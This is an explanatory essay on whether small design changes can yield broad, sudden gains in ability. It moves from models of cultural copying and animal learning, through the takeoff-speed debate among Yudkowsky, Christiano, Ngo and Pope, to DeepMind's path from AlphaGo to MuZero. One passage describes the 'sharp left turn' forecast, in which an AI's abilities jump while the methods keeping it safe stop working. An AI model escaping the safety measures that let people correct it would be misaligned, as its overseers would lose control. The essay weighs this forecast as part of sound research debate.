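Transmission fidelity is the probability, *p*, that a learner copies a skill correctly. In the simplest case, one person invents a skill and teaches one learner, who teaches the next, and so on until someone gets it wrong. The inventor certainly has the skill, the first learner has it with probability *p*, the second with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of people who ever have the skill is therefore

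1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.90 the average chain is 10 people long, and with *p* = 0.95 it is 20. If each step takes a 25-year generation, the skill lasts about 500 years instead of 250, which gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else. The same five-point gain has almost no effect on a poor copier, since going from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the average chain from 2 people to about 2.2.

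Whether the first change counts as small depends on how one measures it. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is a modest improvement in the success rate, but it halves the number of mistakes, and halving the mistakes always doubles the length of the chain. The formula has no sudden jump at any value of *p*.

A second chance to learn makes the effect much larger. If each learner has two independent opportunities to pick up the skill, copying fails only when both go wrong. At *p* = 0.90 that happens once in 100 attempts, so the average chain has 100 people. At 0.95 it happens once in 400, so the average chain has 400. This helps explain why real populations are more sensitive to fidelity than single chains. Lewis and Laland build on *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010), which modelled a skill's lifetime in a population and found that it rose exponentially with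 fidelity.

Real skills also vary in difficulty. A child can learn to throw a stone after a few demonstrations but may need years to learn to build a boat. If a skill survives only once people copy it well enough, easy skills will become permanent earlier than hard ones. So as a species gradually gets better at copying, its stock of skills will grow gradually too, even if each skill switches quite suddenly from dying out to lasting.

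Techniques with many parts that all have to be right complicate this objection. Suppose a technique lasts only if learners have at least an even chance of mastering all its steps, and they learn each step with probability *p*. A technique of *n* steps needs *p*ⁿ to be at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.90 the longest technique that lasts has 6 steps, and at 0.95 it has 13. Better copying therefore makes skills last longer and allows more complicated ones to be passed on. The maximum number of steps still increases gradually, but the increase becomes steeper as copying approaches perfection.

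### A threshold in a simulated culture

Lewis and Laland tested whether better copying could produce cumulative culture without a major change in the brain. Their computer model tracks the ideas and techniques, called traits, of a whole group. The group starts with two simple traits. At each step, it either invents a simple trait from scratch, combines two traits, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. The model represents better copying only indirectly, as a lower rate of loss, because traits that people copy well last longer.

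They varied the four rates and ran each simulation for 5,000 steps. The loss rate had by far the largest effect, explaining 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the culture became by itself. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of new inventions had no significant effect. When more than half of all events were losses, the group sometimes had no culture. At exactly half, a little accumulation was possible, and when the loss rate fell to 0.4, the number, complexity and usefulness of traits rose sharply.

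Much of this threshold follows from arithmetic. In these runs, every event that isn't a loss adds a trait. A group with a loss rate of 0.6 loses six traits for every four it gains, so its culture shrinks, while at 0.4 it grows. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important factor.

Culture may thus have a real version of the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor example, since it grows only when people gain more than one trait for each one they lose. A small change in the brain could take a species across that threshold. Growth after that depends on how people create new traits. If a larger culture also has more events per year, then with a loss rate of 0.4 the number of traits can grow exponentially in groups that mainly combine and modify existing traits, but it levels off in groups that rely more on inventing from scratch.

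The model shows only that a modest improvement in copying could have been enough. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that in 2012 nobody had measured how faithfully different species copy, so nobody could tell where chimpanzees stood relative to the threshold or how quickly human ancestors crossed it.

### Remembering things in order

A better memory for the order of events could have made people much better at copying. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) suggests that humans remember this order accurately, while other animals remember roughly which things happened and how recently. This ability would have wide effects. To copy a technique, a learner must remember which step came first, and sentences, plans, melodies, calculations and judgements about cause and effect also depend on order.

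Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 experiments on more than a dozen species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon earns food by pecking after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green then red, or the same colour twice. Pigeons took about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% accuracy. People passed 95% within 25 trials per sequence when the team gave them the same task. In another study, macaques reached 70% after 400 trials per sequence of tones, while people reached 90% after 30. The animals could tell the individual lights and sounds apart, so their difficulty was with the order.

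The team explains the errors with a simple model in which each stimulus leaves a trace in memory. The strength of the trace, *m*, rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 when it is gone:

- While the stimulus is present, *m* changes at the rate *r*₁(1 − *m*).
- While it is absent, *m* changes at the rate −*r*₂*m*.

The constants *r*₁ and *r*₂ determine how quickly traces form and fade. Suppose a light brings its own trace four fifths of the way to 1, and that a trace halves while another light is on. After red then green, the red trace is 0.4 and the green trace 0.8. After green then green, they are 0 and 0.96. After green then red, they are 0.8 and 0.4, and after red then red they are 0.96 and 0.

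If we plot each pair of traces as a point on a graph, the distance between two points measures how similar the sequences are in memory. Red–green is 0.43 from green–green, 0.57 from green–red and 0.98 from red–red, so an animal with this kind of memory should find green–green hardest to tell from red–green, and red–red easiest. Pigeons and dogs show the same order of difficulty. Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. The team adjusted the rates separately for each experiment, which helped the fit, but the model also predicted how zebra finches would respond to some sequences they had never encountered in training.

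The theory also offers an explanation for why other animals lack such a useful memory. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so ten different events can form 100,000 sequences of five. Remembering them precisely may take more capacity than a smaller brain has available. If so, better sequence memory might be a simple change in principle that benefits an animal only once its brain has grown.

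The 2017 review included no experiments on apes, a serious gap in a theory about what separates humans from them. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) addressed this gap by testing bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. The bonobos did not remember sequences with any precision, while all five human participants learned the task almost at once, reaching 79% correct after about 22 trials on average.

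Reindl and colleagues (2025) challenged the theory in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, finding that both humans and chimpanzees distinguish sequences more easily when the order makes causal or logical sense. Animals' poor performance with arbitrary lights and sounds might therefore partly reflect how little the order means to them. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, reply that the same findings support their theory. The theory holds only that animals do not store order faithfully, which is compatible with their detecting it, so an improvement in chimpanzees doesn't refute it. Evidence that chimpanzees learn arbitrary sequences as quickly as people do would count against it.

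Humans and animals may instead use the same mechanism with different settings. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) considers whether differences in chunking, or storing several items as one unit, could explain the gap. Adjusting an existing mechanism would be an even smaller design change than adding a new kind of memory, although it could still need a large brain to be worthwhile. Nobody has yet linked either change to a particular gene or shown that it came before the other human abilities it is supposed to explain.

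### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learn from demonstrators

When Lewis and Laland published their model, the evidence for cumulative culture in other animals was weak and disputed. Two experiments in 2024 made the boundary between humans and other animals less clear. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 in all, a box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball inside and let the drawer close. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

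Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, a bee had to push one tab aside before it could push a second and reach sugar water. No bee solved this alone, and the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train demonstrators. A third of the untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without getting a reward for the first step.

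These animals learned something from others that they had failed to discover themselves, an ability that many researchers had considered unique to humans. But people supplied the original solutions, and failing to find one in a few weeks or months does not prove that an animal never could. Neither experiment showed a skill growing more complex over many generations. The experiments do show that a bee's brain is enough for one important part of cumulative culture, so that part alone cannot explain human success.

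Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that other species also accumulate changes in their traditions and pass them on faithfully, but that these traditions stay within narrow limits. Human culture can keep growing into new areas, with no obvious limit to what people can make or describe. Morgan suggests that other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences of actions or to set themselves intermediate goals. A person can decide to make string for a net to catch fish, and can later use the string for something else.

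If they are right, accurate copying is necessary but not enough. A species that copied perfectly but could only imagine two-step techniques would preserve those techniques but never invent a boat. The important change would then be in what an individual can think about, and it might resemble the sequence memory that Ghirlanda and colleagues propose.

### Culture needs minds that can absorb it

Apes raised by people are evidence against an extreme version of the cultural explanation. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that an individual human and an individual chimpanzee have virtually the same intelligence, and that chimpanzees fall behind only because they do not imitate reliably enough. Leavens and colleagues describe several home-raised apes, including Gua and Washoe, chimpanzees who learned to point in answer to questions. Their upbringing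 clearly mattered, since institution-raised apes seldom learn to communicate in such ways. But no home-raised ape has learned to read a textbook or do algebra, although ordinary children with the same opportunities can.

Copying a skill also takes intelligence. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that trial and error may preserve a skill better than exact imitation, because no two situations are the same. Someone who copies a boat builder's every movement will fail when the next log is a different shape, unless they understand what the boat builder is trying to do and can adjust. On this view, better individual problem solving helps a species pass on skills faithfully, so the explanations based on individual ability and accumulated culture overlap.

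Individual ability and accumulated culture may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. To explain this, the team proposes that animals with more chances to learn from others face stronger selection for learning in general, which also helps them when they are alone. One comparison of two species cannot establish this, but it fits with the idea that human ability and human culture each helped the other grow.

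It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of human achievement comes from brains and what percentage from culture. The two may multiply, like the length and width of a field, so that neither contributes a separate share. Apes in human homes have access to human culture but lack a human brain, and people 40,000 years ago had the brain but little of today's culture. Neither group developed nuclear technology, which supports Yudkowsky's view that it needed both better brains and better communication.

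His third premise holds in a narrower form. A civilisation's abilities are broader than any one person's, but almost any healthy child can learn nuclear physics, metallurgy or chemistry. Individuals have this broad capacity to learn, and no other ape has it to a similar degree. The cultural explanation is therefore compatible with a small change in the brain having very broad effects, whether the change was in copying, sequence memory or imagination. It also implies that most of those effects appeared only after thousands of generations had accumulated knowledge worth learning.

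## Whether the human case carries over to AI training

Even if a small change in the brain gave our ancestors their unusually broad abilities, AI developers can expect something similar only if AI training resembles human evolution in the ways that mattered. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument have mostly disputed this resemblance.

### Selection for fitness and selection for usefulness

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection barely favoured the abilities that now set humans apart. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends only slightly on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. This slight dependence is why evolution eventually produced humans. But selection had done so little to develop these abilities that we should not be surprised if a few simple changes to an ape would improve them enormously.

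His general rule is that a process improves gradually on whatever it selects for, while other traits can change very fast. One reason is that selection tends to use up easy improvements. If a simple mutation would help chimpanzees find much more food, it has probably spread already, and only smaller gains remain. Easy improvements in scientific ability could remain unused for millions of years, because an ape that had them would not have more offspring than other apes.

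Selection also doesn't favour skills because they will matter to distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. As the environment changes, a skill that made no difference to survival can suddenly start to matter. Developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

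He also argues that the human case should change people's minds only so much. Even if intelligence grows smoothly when designers select for it, the human leap could have happened because evolution was selecting for something else. Call the probability of that explanation *p*, assuming intelligence is otherwise smooth. The leap then had a probability of at least *p* if intelligence is smooth, and at most 1 if it tends to leap even when designers select for it. Observing the leap can therefore multiply the odds of the "leaping" view by no more than 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.5, someone who started at 20% should end no higher than 33%. With *p* = 0.1, they could reach 71%.

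The strength of the human case therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation was to begin with. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability.

### What the leap reveals about possible minds

In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that we can learn something about the space of possible designs from the human case, whatever evolution was selecting for (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In some parts of that space, he wrote, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

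This is a good defence of the claim that such changes exist, but it does not show how developers will come across them. Yudkowsky accepted that generality would probably rise along a somewhat different curve if developers aimed for it. He complained that Christiano never worked out what that curve would be, and assumed that smooth progress was the default once he had set the human case aside.

Yudkowsky challenged that default by asking for cases in which 95% of a technology had produced even 10% of its impact. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But customers in these markets tend to choose the same product, so a slightly better one can end up with a much larger business. The examples are therefore better evidence of sudden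 jumps in impact than of sudden jumps in ability.

Christiano also argued that if generality is very useful, developers will give up speed or spend more money to get it early, so it should first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", but thought such a system might not stay weak for long. Developers with a working design could run a version a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many processors. Human evolution took about three million years to triple the size of the brain. This difference between evolution and AI development makes an abrupt advance more likely.

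*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends the idea of a leap by picturing designs as points in a landscape, with better designs higher up. Evolution moves through this landscape in short steps, because children closely resemble their parents. If short steps led to a large gain in intelligence, the ground must have been steep. A process that seeks the steepest route towards intelligence should be more likely to find such slopes than one that aims at something else.

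A reader of the essay replied that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence only recently and then made steady progress, which looks sudden compared with the long period before it. The gradual increase in the size of fossil skulls is consistent with this, though skulls cannot show changes in how brains were wired.

### Two questions about apes and developers

Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), concentrating on the ability to accumulate culture. He thought the reply depended on the answers to two questions:

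- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? Ngo gave this a 50% probability.
- Will people continually pursue all the simple yet powerful changes to their AIs? He gave this 30%.

If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15%. Ngo warned that his numbers were very rough. He moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff because the questions cover a small share of what matters.

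Ngo's question about apes is whether perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could have made them good at it, without larger brains or better social skills. He clarified this after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that some series of changes obviously did make the descendants of apes good at culture. If such selection would have worked, evolution could have made apes good at culture but didn't, as Christiano's reply implies. If not, culture depends on other abilities, and even a process that selected for culture all along might produce a leap once those abilities were in place.

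Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

**Selection did not directly favour culture (45%).** Language doesn't help a lone speaker, and listeners may deceive or exploit anyone who shares information. Yet altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and the biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language also started among relatives. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine chimpanzees gaining useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding.

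**Culture is not very useful without better general and social skills (40%).** Knowledge lasts much longer once copying is accurate, and it may also be worth more in a larger group. If so, improvements in other skills could make culture valuable quite abruptly.

**Culture is too complex to evolve without those skills (15%).** Human infants learn language easily, and this ability may build on others that evolved earlier.

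Only the lack of direct selection supports Christiano's view. The other explanations, with a combined probability of 55%, suggest that an important ability can appear rapidly once its prerequisites are in place, even if developers have wanted it from the start.

Ngo is more doubtful that developers would know what to change. He notes that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He also suspects that scientists who had never seen an animal with culture would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Since training sets the details of a neural network automatically, researchers may have little idea what their networks lack.

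Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. They can reward tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. Ngo calls the mismatch between what is rewarded and what is wanted "capabilities misspecification". Usefulness is then partly a by-product of training, as scientific ability was of evolution. By Christiano's own rule, by-products can change quickly.

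Christiano answers that this may happen within one training run but not across the whole field, where developers keep methods that work. Ngo adds, in Christiano's favour, that people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an AI with serious gaps can still earn money. An animal has to do everything itself to survive, so a partial version of a human ability is less valuable in nature than in a workplace.

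### Did evolution overlook culture?

Shah objected to treating culture as something evolution had tried and failed to produce. He compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra for a new project and learns it much faster than a beginner would because of the physics. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would rise suddenly, but it would be odd to attribute this to an earlier oversight, since the student had been trying to learn physics.

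Shah preferred to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what a process selects for. Evolution selected for reproductive success, so an ape with slightly more culture had an advantage only if it left more offspring. On this view, even developers who searched as blindly as natural selection would make steady progress in usefulness, as long as they judged their systems by it.

Ngo replied that culture eventually brought humans enormous reproductive success, so we can also describe evolution as selecting for fitness badly. Shah agreed this was not wrong but found it less helpful for making predictions, because people are much better than evolution at long-term planning.

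To test their intuitions, Shah and Ngo imagined a breeding programme that selected whichever monkeys seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected progress to be much smoother than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap like the one humans made. They had no experimental results to settle the question.

I think Shah is right that the selection target matters more than the intelligence of the selector.

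As Shah argues, AI developers select for usefulness, so they are unlikely to neglect a useful ability for as long as evolution went without selecting for scientific ability. But developers can judge a system only after training it, so a new system could still be far better than the last.

### What AI has already learned from human culture

By September 2021, Ngo had developed a more specific version of Christiano's reply. He thought it unlikely that the basic algorithms of the brain had changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because the two brains are so similar and the time was short. He attributed the gap in ability to three differences:

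- Humans have bigger brains.
- Humans have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, which make them better at learning from others.
- Humans grow up in a rich culture.

On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but don't direct it towards the skills that a modern economy needs. Evolution could not select strongly for applying intelligence to technology until there was a culture to learn from, and culture could not build up until apes were good at learning from each other. AI models learn from human language from the start of training. Ngo infers that they already have the benefit that culture gave humans, and that it won't produce large gains in later systems.

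Ngo's account weakens the prediction of a jump but supports the claim that small changes can have broad effects. Making an infant pay more attention to speech is a small change to the brain, but in the right surroundings it could let the infant learn any subject that people teach.

He predicted from this that chimpanzees with human-like motivation and a human upbringing could do a range of jobs, mostly manual labour but perhaps also operating machinery. He also predicted that an AI that had learned only to answer questions would have about as much difficulty acting in the real world as chimpanzees have learning science. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who commented on his draft, doubted the comparison because she thought predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do.

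Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that AI might have other thresholds ahead. Reducing the error rate at each step of reasoning could bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering or strategy, much as better copying does in culture. Shulman added that AIs might develop forms of culture that would not work for humans.

Yudkowsky declined to list the abilities he thought AI systems still lacked, because he did not want to help anyone build them. He said he had a more detailed picture than Ngo supposed, but he has not published it, so nobody else can assess it.

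In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the human leap can happen only once. Humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. An AI could improve our physics, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some. He also notes that most of this leap happened between early humans and people today, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans. His argument is convincing about language and technology, but other steps from nothing to something may remain, such as the new forms of culture that Shulman had in mind.

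### Learning that outlives the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the most detailed case against the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He was responding to forecasts of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow across many domains while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause with no counterpart in AI training.

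Evolution shapes an animal's brain through its genes, and the brain then learns throughout the animal's life. When the animal dies, nearly everything it has learned disappears and only the slight change in the population's genes remains, so its offspring have to start learning again.

Pope estimates how much learning this wastes. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one evolution makes. Even if people passed on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Once humans could pass on a useful amount of learning, progress had to speed up enormously, even if individual brains were improving smoothly. The numbers are only illustrative, since a brain update and a genetic change are very different, but the ratio is so large that the argument doesn't depend on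 their accuracy.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, which directly adjusts what the model has learned, instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computing power because each model uses far more than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of their training would be a modest gain, far smaller than the factor in Pope's estimate.

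Pope also argues that human breadth came from the growth of science and other knowledge, which gave each generation better material to learn from, rather than from "some small architectural modification" to the brain. People today learn from childhood in the modern world instead of carrying Stone Age skills into an unfamiliar one, so Pope regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. If he is right, human history gives no reason to expect an AI to become much more general without a matching expansion of its training data.

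He does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AIs could speed up AI research or gather new data for their own training. But he thinks forecasters should study these processes directly, and he expects them to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

### Replies to Pope

Some critics object to the word "no" in Pope's title. If civilisation had emerged through millions of years of steady progress, forecasters would have counted that as evidence that AI will progress steadily too. The leap that actually happened must then be at least slight evidence against steady progress in AI. Pope could answer that the leap provides no further evidence once we know its cause, but then we must be confident that he has found the cause.

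A more damaging reply is to dispute his explanation, because other animals can already pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and in parts of a monkey's brain about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If passing on learning was so useful and animals already had the means to do it, it is strange that no other species took it further.

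Critics suggest that a tradition might need a particular starting form before it can spread and improve by itself, just as a disease keeps spreading only if each patient infects, on average, more than one other person. Apes might have been able to copy such a tradition for millions of years before any of them discovered it. A leap caused by such a discovery would be much harder to rule out for AI.

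Pope's defenders can reply that imitation carries far less information than speech and that most animal traditions do not keep improving. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the change that produced speech part of the explanation, and nobody knows how small or sudden that change was.

Critics also think that AI systems waste more learning than Pope allows. In 2023, GPT-4 could not carry over what a user had explained in one conversation to the next. This resembles the loss of an animal's learning when it dies, and a method for keeping such lessons might bring a sudden gain. The size of the gain would depend on how much useful learning takes place in conversations relative to training, and the critics give no figure to compare with Pope's.

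### Which differences matter for which claim

Most of these differences affect only the prediction of a jump. They give no reason to doubt that small changes with broad effects exist.

| Difference between human evolution and AI development | Claim that such changes exist | Prediction of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Developers select for usefulness (Christiano) | Unaffected | Weaker, unless training rewards a poor substitute for usefulness |
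| People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities (*Continuing the takeoffs debate*) | Unaffected | Weaker for economic usefulness |
| AI learns from human culture from the start (Ngo) | Unaffected | Weaker for gains from culture |
| Language and cumulative technology can begin only once (Vinding) | Unaffected | Weaker for those two steps |
| AI training does not discard most of its learning (Pope) | Weaker, because knowledge explains much of human breadth | Much weaker, if his explanation is right |
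| Developers can enlarge a working design quickly (Yudkowsky and Christiano) | Unaffected | Stronger |

Pope's argument is still compatible with the narrower claim that some small design changes have broad effects. Something allowed our ancestors to pass on far more of their learning than other apes do. If it was a small genetic change, its effects were very broad, but only because each brain was already learning a great deal that would otherwise have been lost at death.

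## From AlphaGo to MuZero: a Go program that became a general algorithm

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI company DeepMind turned a program that played only Go into a method that could learn 60 games. Its researchers did this mostly by removing parts that tied the program to Go or to what people knew about it. They published what they changed at each step and how well each new version played, a record that biologists lack for the human brain.

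In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. The game was much harder for computers than chess, because there are many more possible moves and it is difficult to tell who is ahead.

### AlphaGo: starting from human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which combined a policy network that proposed promising moves with a value network that estimated who would win from a given position. The team trained AlphaGo on games between human experts and then on games it played against itself. Without looking ahead, the networks matched the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With lookahead, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Many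 people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero: removing the human games

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that learned without any human games. The team also removed the hand-designed board features from its input, leaving only the positions of the stones. They merged the two networks into one and dropped "rollouts", the fast random games that earlier programs played to the end to guess who was winning.

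AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, whereas the version that played Lee had used 48.

Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 every second. Someone playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many.

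### How search and a network improve each other

AlphaGo Zero improved by combining a network with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. For each position, the network outputs a probability *p*ₐ for every move *a*, and a value *v* for the expected result. The search follows hundreds of lines of play, favouring moves that have a high *p*ₐ, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. It visits good moves more often, so each move's share of the visits, πₐ, is usually a better guide to its strength than *p*ₐ.

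The program chooses moves in this way for both sides until the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training reduces in the next version, AlphaZero. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, it is

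(*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *p*ₐ.

The first term moves the network's value towards the actual result. The second moves its probabilities towards the search's conclusions.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The search finds that the first move loses stones a few turns later, and it divides its visits 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%. The second part of the formula then equals 1.72, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network matched those shares. After training, the network is more likely to favour the second move before any search. The next search can start from this better guess and look further ahead, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

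This loop requires that the program can work out what position follows each move and that every game ends with a clear result, both of which are true of Go.

### AlphaZero: one method for three games

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop but dropped most of what still depended on Go. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero did not use this method. AlphaZero also predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws.

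AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new network won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero updated a single network continually. The team used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. They adjusted only the amount of random exploration, based on the typical number of legal moves in each game.

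| Game | Training needed to overtake a leading program | Opponent in the final match | Wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo evaluated positions using rules that experts had refined by hand. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network directed the search to more promising moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

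The design changes from AlphaGo Zero were small, because the basic learning method stayed the same, but the amount of computation was large. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. A single TPU would take more than two years to generate as many games as 5,000 could in four hours.

### MuZero: removing the rules

AlphaZero could look ahead because its developers had supplied the rules. A robot or a factory controller has no rulebook giving the exact result of every action. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the supplied rules with a model that MuZero learned for itself. The model has three parts:

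- A representation function turns the board or the recent screen images into a set of numbers, called the hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function estimates the best moves and the eventual result from a hidden state.

MuZero searches through these predicted states. During training, it predicts five steps ahead along sequences it has played, and the training program adjusts all three parts to reduce the errors in reward, value and choice of move. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for choosing actions, so it need not resemble a board. When MuZero makes a real move, the actual rules of the game still determine the result.

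MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It also learned 57 Atari video games, on which earlier methods that planned with a learned model had done poorly. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the score of a human tester, against 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games after training for 12 hours, compared with five days for R2D2.

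Lookahead search mattered more during training than during play. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training method with one that learned action values without search, the new version learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score. But once trained, MuZero played Atari games well with almost no search, and searching longer before each move improved its scores only slightly, because the network had already learned most of what search could add.

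### A general method that produces specialists

The learning algorithm behind AlphaZero and MuZero is general, but the individual trained players are not. DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each board game. A trained Go network cannot be used to play chess, because it has no way to represent a bishop. Shogi and chess have much more in common, including kings, pawns and checkmate, but DeepMind still trained AlphaZero's shogi network from random weights. These experiments therefore show no transfer from one game to another.

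The skill can be brittle even within a single game. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won almost every game, although human amateurs could beat it easily. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to prevent the stones' capture. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. Extra training protected KataGo against known versions of the attack, but newly trained opponents still beat it.

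Programs that play against themselves learn most about the positions that self-play often produces, and these rings are probably rare in self-play. A human player can apply the rule for capturing stones to an unfamiliar shape. KataGo misjudged the rings even though it is far stronger than people in ordinary games, so its skill had generalised less well than its results suggested. People may have similar blind spots, but nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a person to find them.

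### Does simple design beat accumulated knowledge?

AlphaGo Zero reopened the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2008, Hanson had doubted that a better basic design would matter as much as accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against this view. Its developers had discarded all the Go strategy that people had developed over centuries, and it played better as a result. Within two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far stronger than them, without improving their own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

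Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that do one job better than any person, such as those for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but most practical problems still require complicated combinations of tools. He had never denied that AI could progress quickly in a narrow domain. His question was whether one system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and success at one well-defined game is little evidence either way.

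Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he argued that if Hanson were right about how AI develops, even narrow progress would have been slower and would have needed parts from many companies.

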